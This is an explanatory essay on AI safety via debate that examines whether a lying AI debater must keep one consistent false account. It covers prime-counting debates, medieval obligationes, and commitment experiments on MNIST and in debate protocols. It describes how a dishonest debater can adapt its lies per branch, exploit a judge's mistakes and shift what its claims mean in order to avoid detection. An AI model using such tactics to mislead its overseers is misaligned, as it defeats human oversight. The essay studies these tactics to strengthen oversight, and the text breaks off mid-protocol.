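# Must a lying AI debater keep one consistent false account of the world?

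## Recursive debate and the argument that lies must fit together

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, on their own. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, whose verdict becomes the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, still count it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly.

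Part of the hope for debate rests on the common belief that a liar must invent a false account of the world and keep it consistent while an opponent probes it. A truthful debater doesn't have this problem, because true statements never contradict one another. Whether a liar must actually keep the false account consistent depends a good deal on the rules of the debate.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues would instruct a human judge in ordinary language, for instance to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays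 against a copy of itself, as the strongest Go programs do. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

These rules don't assign either debater to the false side. Here, the *liar* is a debater who defends an answer it believes is false, and the *honest debater* is one who defends an answer it believes is true. The designers hope that lying will lose debates and that training will therefore leave no liars.

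The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. No one ever lists all the considerations that bear on Alaska and Bali. A debater should also lose for changing the subject. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

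The points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a tree. Each claim has subclaims that support or attack it, and those have their own. A *branch* is a subclaim that a debater could open, a *path* is the sequence of subclaims that the debaters do open, and a *leaf* is a claim small enough for the judge to check. Justifying the right answer may take the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path can stand in for the tree if strong opponents chose it.

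Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan how a debate can give the judge evidence about claims that nobody examined. One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other follows a path down it, looking for a flawed leaf. A capable opponent will head for a flaw if there is one, so a path that ends at a sound leaf is evidence that the unexamined leaves are sound too. Similarly, an amateur Go player who watches one game between two professionals can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even without being able to evaluate the moves. Barnes cautioned that a transcript supports the winning answer only if the losing side was raising the criticisms that mattered.

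Debate becomes *recursive* when a debater splits a claim into subclaims, someone picks one, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. Even an argument that looks like one long chain of steps can be split this way. A debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the opponent chooses which half to examine. Ten such choices narrow a chain of a thousand steps to a single step.

Debates between people showed the need for explicit recursion. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates held in 2019 over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In free-text debates, the liar could often ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. The team therefore limited each round to one narrow claim and let the last round decide the whole debate.

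In the 2018 game, a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) interpret the original proposal to mean that judges should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie, but they warn that a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

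Irving and colleagues say the game's usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think this has to be tested in each setting, and they offered only a small experiment on images of handwritten digits and some informal games between people. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own).

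### What the 2018 theorem shows

The best-known formal result about debate concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The running time may grow exponentially. The class includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and counting an enormous collection of objects when each one is easy to check.

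The judge in the theorem is an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time: its running time, too, grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By itself such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater may hand it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, which contains problems like Sudoku, hard to solve and easy to verify. Adding an opponent, and then more rounds, extends its reach further. A debate over a question q has the logical form

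∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

A debate can be written as a logical formula that is true when Alice can make an opening statement, and then answer whatever Bob replies at each turn, so that the judge ends by saying yes. Any problem in PSPACE translates into a formula of this kind with polynomially many turns. It follows that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in debate gives the right answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

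Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. In a smaller example, there are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice lies and claims there are seven.

- Bob asks how many lie below 8. Alice says four, which is true, so she now stands behind three primes from 8 to 15. Bob opens that half.
- Alice puts one prime between 8 and 11, again truthfully. That leaves two between 12 and 15, and Bob opens that range.
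- Alice puts one between 12 and 13, which leaves one between 14 and 15. Bob opens that pair.
- Alice concedes that 14 is not prime. She is left defending the claim that 15 is, and the judge works out that 15 is 3 times 5.

Alice's numbers were consistent with one another, since at every step the two halves added up to the total she had claimed. She lost because the extra prime had to be counted somewhere, and the judge could check that count.

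The theorem makes two large assumptions, that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest Alice needs that power because she has to know the exact count before she can defend it, and for large numbers that takes an enormous calculation. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. In the interview, Barnes called the assumption of unbounded debaters "totally unreasonable".

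Later theory has mostly tried to remove the advantage a liar might gain when computing power is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that earlier theory had left open whether this advantage exists. They designed protocols for a narrower class of problems in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computation. Li and colleagues go further and find that, when a claim's truth does not depend on a few fragile subclaims, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, caution that training may not find a winning honest strategy even if one exists. They also think no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of PSPACE-hard problems.

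The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, so a liar could easily work out an entire false account, check it for contradictions and store it. It would still lose under optimal play, because the honest debater has a winning reply to everything it might say. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that liars lose *because* consistency is computationally hard, which needs a separate argument.

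### The argument in five premises

People usually put the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A false answer conflicts with some truths.
2. The opponent may open any branch.
3. So the liar needs an answer for every branch.
4. Those answers must agree with one another.
5. Holding such a set of answers costs more than telling the truth.

If all five premises hold, an honest debater has an easier job than an equally able liar. These premises compare lying with telling the truth, whereas the central claim of 2018 compares lying with refuting a lie. Someone could accept either comparison and reject the other.

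The clearest illustration of this intuition is a game that Irving and colleagues devised for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may make true or false claims, but each may also show the judge one actual pixel of the photograph. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, cannot admit that the green spot is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the spot is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of that thin rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then reveals that pixel.

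This example illustrates premise 1 well but premise 4 less well, because Bob's problem is that his story contradicts the photograph. He would have the same problem even if his lies were consistent with one another.

Premise 5 is clearer in the blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018). Staff had played the game informally, and the honest side tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie". The players were people, and the post doesn't give the number of games. Slowing the questions helps a liar who makes up answers on the spot much more than one who has worked out the whole false picture beforehand, so these liars were presumably improvising.

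*Debate*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, applies this intuition to language models. It describes an honest model that finds it easier to keep "a consistent story", while the dishonest one struggles with the details it has made up. The chapter says telling the truth might also "reduce the cognitive load", but gives no measurement of that load in a model. It lists the advantage of honesty as one of the assumptions behind debate, and later discusses ways it could fail, such as a liar stalling until the judge runs out of patience.

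The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but a conflict with the truth hurts the liar only if somebody can find it, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), worried about arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Premise 2 depends on the rules. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020, the debaters first settle which objections they will contest, and the next round takes up one of them. The team had not decided who should choose that objection, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. A liar can then avoid objections it would rather not discuss. Barnes later described a remedy to Filan: either debater may choose the objection in exchange for a small deduction from its score, which an honest debater regains on reaching the flaw.

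Most of the trouble lies in premise 3, which has two meanings. "The liar needs an answer for every branch" may mean that the liar must have all the answers ready before the debate begins, or only that the liar must be able to produce an answer for whichever branch the opponent opens, once it is opened. These requirements differ greatly in the prime-counting game. A complete false table for the numbers below 16 has 15 halfway counts, and Alice needed four of them. For numbers of up to 30 binary digits, the table would hold more than a billion counts, and Alice would need 30 in a debate. She also didn't have to decide at the outset which composite number to pass off as prime. When Bob asked, she could still have chosen to put the surplus below 8 instead.

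Barnes ran into the same gap. She told Filan that she had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they would need, perhaps by writing them all down and then referring only to that list. She gave the idea up because the tree of places a debate might go is too large for anyone, even an honest debater, to write out.

Premise 2 supports only the weaker meaning. The opponent may open any branch but still follows a single path, and the basic game requires the liar just to answer whatever comes up along it. Premise 5 is persuasive mainly under the stronger meaning, in which the liar must keep an entire false account of the world consistent.

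## Consistency everywhere and consistency on one branch

Having every answer ready and being able to produce the next one correspond to two kinds of consistency, and a little notation separates them.

### Two definitions

We can model a debater's strategy as a function σ that takes a question q and the history h of questions and answers so far, and returns an answer σ(q, h). The function includes the history because the basic rules let a debater answer the same question differently after different earlier exchanges.

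An *assignment* A gives one fixed answer to every possible question, regardless of earlier questions and answers. An assignment is *coherent* if its answers follow the rules that connect them, even if some of the answers are false. For example, the counts for two halves of a range must add up to the count for the whole.

- A strategy has *global consistency* if there is one coherent assignment that agrees with every history the strategy can produce: ∃A ∀h (h agrees with A).
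- A strategy has *path consistency* if, for every history the strategy can produce, there is some coherent assignment that agrees with it: ∀h ∃A (h agrees with A).

Global consistency and path consistency differ only in the order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every". Every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of every child. Similarly, path consistency doesn't imply global consistency, because the assignment may change with the history. Global consistency does imply path consistency.

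A successful adaptive liar stays consistent within the debate that takes place (path consistency) but not across all the debates that could have taken place (global consistency). A judge who reads one transcript cannot detect this, because the transcript fits a coherent account of the world whether or not the liar had that account in mind. Detecting it requires comparing what the debater said in this debate with what it would have said in another, and the basic game gives nobody a way to do that.

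### The player who changes the word

A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues described a simple case. One player thinks of a word and another tries to guess it by asking questions. The player with the word can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesser gets close, provided the new word has all the properties already revealed. Or the player can have no word at all, and give whichever answer leaves the most words possible. (This is a version of twenty questions, which researchers have also had language models play.)

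Suppose the possible words are bat, cow, dog, pig, owl, hawk and wasp, and the cheat always keeps the larger group.

- The guesser asks "Does it fly?" Four of the seven fly, so the cheat says yes. The guesser then asks "Is it a mammal?" Only the bat is a flying mammal, so the cheat says no, which leaves owl, hawk and wasp.
- With the questions reversed, the guesser first asks "Is it a mammal?" Four of the seven are mammals, so the cheat says yes. Only one of those four flies, so the cheat answers no to "Does it fly?" That leaves cow, dog and pig.

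In one game the word is a flying non-mammal, and in the other it is a mammal that does not fly. Each game has no contradiction, since three words still fit. But no single word fits both games, so the cheat has path consistency without global consistency.

Cheating helps the player only by removing the guesser's chance of getting lucky. A guesser who splits the list as evenly as possible needs at most three questions to get from seven words to one, whether or not the player cheats. When one word remains, the cheat can announce it, and it will fit every answer given, so the only false claim in the game is that the player had a word in mind from the start.

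### A medieval game of defending a falsehood

Logicians in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries studied the same problem in detail. Their *obligationes* were disputations in which an opponent put forward statements one at a time and a respondent granted, denied or doubted each. In the most common kind, the *positio*, the respondent first agreed to defend a statement, usually false, called the *positum*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the point was to see whether the respondent could defend the falsehood coherently, not to examine a real issue.

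*Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles* (Read, 2013) quotes an anonymous treatise of the 1330s that compares a good respondent to a liar, who needs "a good memory" to avoid asserting contraries. The treatise traces the danger to Aristotle, who advised questioners to put forward so many statements that the respondent would forget some of the answers. The respondent therefore has to remember only what he has already said, which is much less than a complete false world. A debater that can reread the transcript barely needs memory for this.

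Walter Burley set out the standard rules at Oxford around 1302. At each step, the respondent looks at the positum together with everything granted so far and the opposite of everything denied so far.

1. If the new statement follows from these, the respondent must grant it.
2. If the new statement is incompatible with them, the respondent must deny it.
3. Otherwise the statement is *irrelevant*, and the respondent answers according to the facts: grant it if true, deny it if false, doubt it if unknown.

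In Burley's example, the opponent puts the positum "You are in Rome" to a respondent who is neither in Rome nor a bishop. The opponent then proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, and it is true because the respondent isn't in Rome, so the respondent grants it. The opponent next proposes "You are a bishop". The respondent has already accepted being in Rome, and being either outside Rome or a bishop, so must grant this too.

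If the opponent starts with "You are a bishop", the respondent denies it because it is irrelevant and false. The respondent has then accepted being in Rome and not being a bishop. "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" conflicts with this, so the respondent must deny it too.

Swapping the order reversed both answers. Each disputation is consistent, but no single assignment of truth-values fits both, because it would have to make the respondent a bishop for one and not for the other. Read gives the same reversal for a related statement, that "You are in Rome" and "You are a bishop" have the same truth-value. More generally, an opponent who begins with a false but possible positum can make the respondent concede any other statement consistent with it, as Uckelman (2012) explains in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*.

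Some of Burley's successors disliked this. Roger Swyneshed, writing between 1330 and 1335, changed what counts as relevant. Under his rules the respondent compares each new statement with the positum alone and ignores all the other answers, so the order makes no difference. "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" is irrelevant and true, so the respondent grants it. "You are a bishop" is irrelevant and false, so the respondent denies it. But the respondent is still bound to grant "You are in Rome", and those three answers cannot all be right. Swyneshed openly accepted that the respondent may grant an "or" statement and deny both its parts.

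A few years before Swyneshed, Richard Kilvington suggested something closer to an ordinary cover story. On one reading, which Read attributes to the historian Mikko Yrjönsuuri, the respondent should answer irrelevant statements as they would stand if the positum were true. If the positum is "You are in Rome", a respondent who is not a bishop would still not be one in Rome, so he denies both "You are a bishop" and "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", in either order.

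| Statement | Burley, "or" statement first | Burley, "bishop" first | Swyneshed, either order | Kilvington, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome | grant | grant | grant | grant |
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | grant | deny | grant | deny |
| You are a bishop | grant | deny | deny | deny |

Global consistency therefore requires that the answers not depend on the order of the questions and that they not contradict one another. Swyneshed's respondent meets only the first condition, and Burley's meets only the second, within each disputation taken separately. Kilvington's respondent meets both here, but has to imagine how things would be if the positum were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an anonymous author developed a similar idea into a full set of rules, but later theorists did not take it up, and Burley's approach became the mainstream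 by the end of the century.

Uckelman compares Swyneshed's game to a written test, which an examiner can hand out before leaving the room, and Burley's to an oral examination, where earlier answers affect what comes next. A globally consistent liar could take the written test, but an adaptive liar needs the oral examination because its answers depend on which questions came before.

### Why a careful liar need not contradict itself

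Burley's respondent never has to accept a contradiction, provided the positum could have been true. Read reports an argument for this by the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who compares the disputation to the proof of Lindenbaum's lemma, a theorem of modern logic. According to the lemma, any consistent set of statements can be extended, without becoming inconsistent, to a complete set, which settles every question.

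The respondent starts with a consistent set containing only the positum, and each answer keeps the set consistent. If the next statement follows from the set, adding it cannot create a contradiction. If the statement conflicts with the set, its opposite follows from the set, so adding the opposite is safe. If neither is the case, the respondent could add the statement or its opposite and the set would stay consistent. Under Burley's rule, the respondent chooses between them according to the facts.

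Questioning alone therefore won't necessarily catch a liar in a contradiction. A liar who starts from a falsehood that could have been true, and who can always tell what follows from what it has said, can keep answering forever without contradicting itself. It doesn't need to plan its answers in advance, because it can settle each one when the question is asked.

Path consistency still depends heavily on the ability to tell what follows from earlier answers. A person who has granted fifty complicated statements may find it very hard to see whether they rule out the fifty-first. Uckelman thinks Burley's version is difficult to play because the respondent must work out again at every step which statements are relevant. Path consistency requires far fewer answers than global consistency, but each answer may require hard reasoning.

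A respondent can easily avoid the reasoning by refusing to commit. Uckelman points out that a respondent could stay consistent by saying "I doubt it" to everything after the positum. Burley's rules forbid this by requiring the respondent to grant irrelevant propositions known to be true and deny irrelevant ones known to be false. A debate needs an equivalent rule, or path consistency is trivial.

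Doubt also lets a respondent change an answer within a single disputation. Suppose the positum is "The king is sitting or you are running", and the respondent isn't running and doesn't know what the king is doing. The respondent doubts "The king is sitting", denies "You are running", and must then grant "The king is sitting" when the opponent repeats it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists giving the same reply to the same statement throughout as a separate sense of consistency, which Swyneshed's rules guarantee but Burley's don't. Burley's respondent still never moves from granting a statement to denying it, so the change of answer involves no contradiction.

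The Lindenbaum construction also suggests how an adaptive liar could become globally consistent. The liar could fix an imaginary list of all possible questions and answer each one as if the opponent had already asked every earlier question on the list. Its answers would then all describe the same false world, though a different list might produce a different one. The drawback is that the liar might have to work out answers to the first 999,999 questions on the list before it could answer the millionth.

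### Nine primes up to 20

In the medieval game, a respondent who avoids contradiction has succeeded. A liar in a recursive debate must also pass the judge's check of the final claim, and consistency may not help with that.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a debate over how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The liar says nine. (In their version the liar also tries to exploit an ambiguous interval; here every range includes both its endpoints.)

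For any range of numbers, let the error be the claimed count minus the true count. The liar has to make the claims for the two parts of a range add up to its claim for the whole, and the true counts add up in the same way. So the errors add up too:

error(whole) = error(left part) + error(right part)

If the error for the whole is not zero, the errors for the two parts cannot both be zero, so at least one part is false.

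By induction, every false count has a false leaf at or below it. A range containing one number is already a leaf, so if its count is false, it is a false leaf. Take a longer range with a false count, and suppose the result holds for all shorter ranges. One of the range's two parts must also have a false count. That part is shorter, so it has a false leaf at or below it, and that leaf is also below the longer range.

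Here is one way the debate might go. At each step the liar gives the true count for the part the opponent leaves unopened. The last column shows how many numbers could still be the extra "prime", assuming the liar falsifies only one.

| Range under debate | True count | Liar's count | Possible extra "primes" |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 to 20 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 (1 and 4) |
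| 4 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 (the number 4) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 (the number 4) |

The extra prime plays the same role as the hidden word. The liar can at first leave it undecided among twelve numbers, and each answer shortens the list. But the word-guessing cheat ends up with a real word, while none of the numbers on the liar's list is prime. When only the number 4 is left, the judge notes that 4 is 2 times 2, and the liar loses.

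Spreading the error across both halves would not help the liar. The liar could say that there are six primes up to 10 and three from 11 to 20, which also makes nine, but then both counts would be false, and the opponent could challenge either one.

The proof needs few assumptions. If a debater supports a false claim with several subclaims that together imply it, at least one subclaim must be false, because true subclaims would make the claim true. If the subclaims do not imply the claim, the opponent can attack that step instead, and the rules of Barnes and colleagues allow objections to an argument's structure as well as its claims. Halving a long chain of steps works for the same reason. Irving and colleagues apply it to computer simulations, but only deterministic ones, in which each state has exactly one correct successor.

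### When making it up becomes adaptive

A liar can make up its counts one at a time without being adaptive in the sense defined above. If the debaters always cut each range at a fixed midpoint, only one sequence of cuts leads to any given range. If the liar also has a fixed rule for placing the extra prime, such as always putting it in the lower half, its answers form a single table that adds up everywhere. The liar is then globally consistent, even if it never writes the table down or works out more than one row of it.

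When the same question can arise by different routes, a liar can be consistent on one branch without being consistent everywhere. Suppose the opponent may cut a range anywhere, and the liar puts the extra prime in the longer part, or in the lower part if the two are equally long.

- The opponent first asks how many primes there are up to 5. The numbers from 6 to 20 form the longer part, so the liar puts the extra prime there and truthfully answers three.
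- In another debate, the opponent first asks for the count up to 10. The two parts are equally long, and the liar puts the extra prime in the lower one, answering five. The opponent then asks for the count up to 5. The parts are again equal, and the liar answers four.

As in the bishop of Rome example, the liar gives a different answer in each debate, counting three primes up to 5 in one debate and four in the other. Its counts add up within each debate, and no table contains both answers.

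A liar could also decide by coin toss or by watching how the judge reacts, which would make even a debate with fixed midpoints adaptive. In all these cases, the liar is still bound by its earlier answers. Once it has claimed five primes up to 10, it can't move the extra one to 15 without contradicting itself.

### What adapting saves

Adapting looks much more attractive in a large debate. Suppose the debate is about how many of the numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 are prime. Repeatedly halving the range produces a binary tree of depth 20, with 1,048,576 leaves. The range contains 82,025 primes, and the liar claims 82,026.

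A liar who writes out the whole false account must give a count for every range in the tree, which comes to 2,097,150 claims besides the total. A single path has 20 splits with two claims at each, or 40 claims. The complete account is more than 50,000 times as large as the part the liar needs.

A fully informed opponent beats both liars with the same strategy. At least one of the two counts the liar has just given is always false, so the opponent compares both with the truth and opens a part whose count is false. The claim under debate is therefore still false after each choice, and after 20 choices it is a false claim about one number, which the judge checks.

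The opponent can win without comparing any two debates, so it doesn't need to know whether the liar prepared its answers or invented them a moment ago, or what the liar would have said on another branch. Global inconsistency is a real defect in the adaptive liar's account, but the opponent doesn't need to exploit it.

So adapting saves the liar a great deal of effort but gives it no other advantage, and it still loses. The saving is large enough to make lying easier than telling the truth in this game, when it is usually the other way around. An adaptive liar can choose almost any numbers that add up, and doesn't need to know how many primes there are. An honest debater needs the correct counts, whether to defend the true total or to find the liar's mistake.

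### The number 4 as a prime

Global consistency can also be easy to maintain. For example, a liar could count primes truthfully except that it treats 4 as prime. When asked about any range, it works out the true count and adds one if the range contains 4.

The liar answers nine for the numbers up to 20, five for 1 to 10, four for 11 to 20, and four for 1 to 5. The counts always add up, because whenever the opponent cuts a range containing 4, exactly one of the two parts contains 4. This holds regardless of the order of the questions or where the opponent cuts. The liar is globally consistent across millions of possible questions, but it calculates each answer on demand rather than storing a table. Compared with an honest debater, its extra work is to check whether 4 is in the range and perhaps add one.

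This undermines the premise that a complete false account must take much more work than the truth, because such an account can be the truth plus a short exception. The debater still needs the true counts, so producing the account takes more work than making up numbers that add up, but hardly more than being honest.

This liar gives up flexibility. The flaw is fixed at 4 before the debate starts, so an opponent who knows the instruction can plan the whole route to it. The adaptive liar hasn't yet decided where the flaw will be, so an opponent can't find it in advance. This difference doesn't matter if the opponent is fully informed and the judge is reliable.

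The "4 is prime" lie is easy to keep consistent partly because the debaters discuss only counts. If the opponent asked whether 2 divides 4, and whether a prime can have a divisor other than 1 and itself, the liar would have to deny that 2 times 2 is 4 or change the definition of a prime. If it changed the definition, it would have to explain why 6 and 8 do not become prime too. Each repair affects the answers to further questions, and in full arithmetic no set of repairs works, because arithmetic proves that 4 is not prime.

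Medieval logicians also faced this difficulty. Read describes disputations in which the positum, the statement the respondent was asked to accept, was impossible, such as "A man is an ass". The respondent could accept it as long as the contradiction was not explicit, but could not then use the rule that anything follows from an impossibility, because that rule would have forced them to grant every statement. The liar who calls 4 a prime needs a similar restriction, and a game limited to counting provides one.

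### When adapting could pay

Adapting might win debates if the judge made mistakes. Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are up to 100, and the judge would wrongly accept a few composite numbers as prime. A liar who knew beforehand that 91 was one of them could commit to 91 from the start. Adapting helps a liar who has to find out during the debate which falsehoods the judge will accept, because the liar can wait until then to choose the extra prime.

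Inconsistency could also help a dishonest debater if claims can change their meaning. Barnes and colleagues found that such a debater could defend one reading of a phrase when the opponent attacked one part of an argument, and a different reading when the opponent attacked another part. The proof that a false claim has a false part assumes that each claim keeps the same meaning whichever part the opponent attacks.

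When a debater splits a false claim into parts, at least one part is false, but an opponent who cannot tell which may examine the wrong one. This can save a liar who fixed the whole account in advance as easily as one who adapts it during the debate.

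## Committing to answers before the branch is chosen

A lying debater that can delay choosing its false claims can adapt them to whatever the opponent examines. One remedy is *commitment*, in which the debater fixes an answer before it knows which branch the opponent will examine. That answer might be a single word or a record of every step in a long calculation.

### The handwritten digits

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested commitment to a single label in a small experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge saw only the four or six pixels they took turns revealing. The debaters could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke and could not lie about them, so a dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

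The judge was a small neural network that the team trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen stroke pixels, then froze. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six. The debaters had no training and chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. The search ran 10,000 of these continuations (rollouts) per move and scored them with the real judge, so the debaters could exploit its weaknesses.

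One debater always argued for the true digit and the other always lied. There were two versions of the game:

- **With commitment**, the liar named its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. The judge compared its scores for the two named digits and ignored the other eight.
- **Without commitment**, the judge chose the digit with the highest of its ten scores, and the liar won if that digit was wrong, whichever it was.

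The committed liar could choose any of the nine false digits, so the team played a separate game for each and gave the liar the win if it won any of them. Taking the best of nine noisy searches overstates how often the liar wins, so they averaged three runs for each digit. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate with commitment would have been about one percentage point lower.

| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, commitment | Liar wins, no commitment | Liar wins, commitment |
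|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% | 49.0% | 16.2% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% | 31.6% | 13.3% |
| 4 | mean | 59.7% | 85.2% | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| 6 | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| 6 | mean | 74.4% | 88.9% | 25.6% | 11.1% |

On average, commitment cut the liar's win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

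The order of play also mattered much less with commitment. Moving second is an advantage in this game. With four pixels, the uncommitted liar won 17.4 percentage points more often when it moved second, while the committed liar won 2.9 points more often. Most of the advantage of moving last apparently came from being able to choose among the wrong digits at the end.

### Why naming one digit helps

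The debaters committed only to a label and could still choose every pixel, but that commitment can make a liar lose a debate it would otherwise win. Suppose the picture is a 4, the honest debater has one pixel left, and the liar moves last. One pixel would rule out a 9 and another would rule out a 1, but no pixel would rule out both. An uncommitted liar waits for the honest debater to reveal one of them, then pushes the judge towards the digit that is still possible. A liar committed to 9 loses once the honest debater reveals the pixel that rules out 9.

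Write σ for the liar's strategy, h for the honest debater's moves and d for a wrong digit. The liar can force a win if:

- with commitment, ∃d ∃σ ∀h (d outscores the true digit)
- without commitment, ∃σ ∀h ∃d (d outscores the true digit)

This is much the same change in the order of quantifiers that separates global consistency from path consistency. The committed liar needs one false digit that works against everything the honest debater might do, while the uncommitted liar can use a different false digit against each line of play. Irving and colleagues similarly explain that declaring the argument in advance helps because it leaves fewer arguments for the debate to cover.

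This liar already knows the judge's weaknesses but still benefits from waiting. Which mistake the judge makes depends partly on what the honest debater shows the judge, and the liar can't know that beforehand.

The lies that still succeeded under commitment were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only stroke pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

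### From pixels to sentences

These percentages are hard to apply to debates in language. A liar in the digit game never makes a false statement after naming its digit, so it has no false details to keep consistent. No one splits a claim into subclaims or opens a branch. A digit's meaning is also fixed, whereas a debater may be able to reinterpret a sentence after committing to it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the digit results promising but asked whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are not easy to check.

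The win rates also depend on how easily a few pixels can fool the judge. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes a later game, played with masked MNIST pictures, that did not test commitment. Its judge needed extra protection against misleading pixels, so the designers made the network approximate an ensemble of three models and searched for the extra pixels that most reduced its confidence in the right digit. An adaptive liar might gain less against a judge that is harder to fool.

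No later experiment seems to have run the same debates between language models with and without commitment. Language-model debates usually fix both answers before the arguments start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt assigns each debater one of two statements and forbids it to concede during the three rounds. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) lets one debater choose between two stances, but that debater must confirm the choice before its opening argument and defend it to the end. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar "open debate" format, in which one debater chooses a position and the other must oppose it.

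Even a direct comparison might find little difference on questions with two possible answers. In the digit game, the uncommitted liar gained by choosing among nine wrong answers. A two-answer question has only one wrong answer, so making the liar name it in advance removes no options. The liar can still adapt its reasons, and restricting those requires it to commit to more than an answer.

### Committing to part of the argument

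The next larger commitment is to the midpoint of a computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol that uses this commitment in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Debater A claims that a known set of instructions, applied to a known input, ends in "yes". The instructions take T steps, use S units of memory, and may include questions that call for human judgement.

The debaters repeatedly halve the computation until one step is left for the judge to check. At each midpoint, A states everything that should be in memory, and B says which half contains a mistake.

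A has to commit to each midpoint before B chooses a half, but can wait until after that choice to pick the next midpoint. A liar can therefore adapt its later answers to B's choices, as long as it doesn't revise a memory state it has already given.

Li and colleagues ask Alice for a broader commitment. She splits her claim into several subclaims and answers all of them before Bob picks one. If her answers don't support the original claim, she loses at once. She then does the same for the subclaim that Bob picked. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, she gives 297 answers, while the complete tree has 970,299 leaves. After seeing Bob's choice, she can no longer move the error between neighbouring branches, but she can still make up everything below the branch he opens.

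### Writing out every step

The largest commitment covers the whole computation. The transcript protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which is Theorem 5.3 in the 2023 paper, has three steps:

1. A writes out a complete transcript of the computation, with one entry for each of the T steps. The last entry is the answer.
2. B names one entry that A supposedly got wrong, along with the other entries needed to work it out.
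3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from them. If it does, A wins, and if not, B wins.

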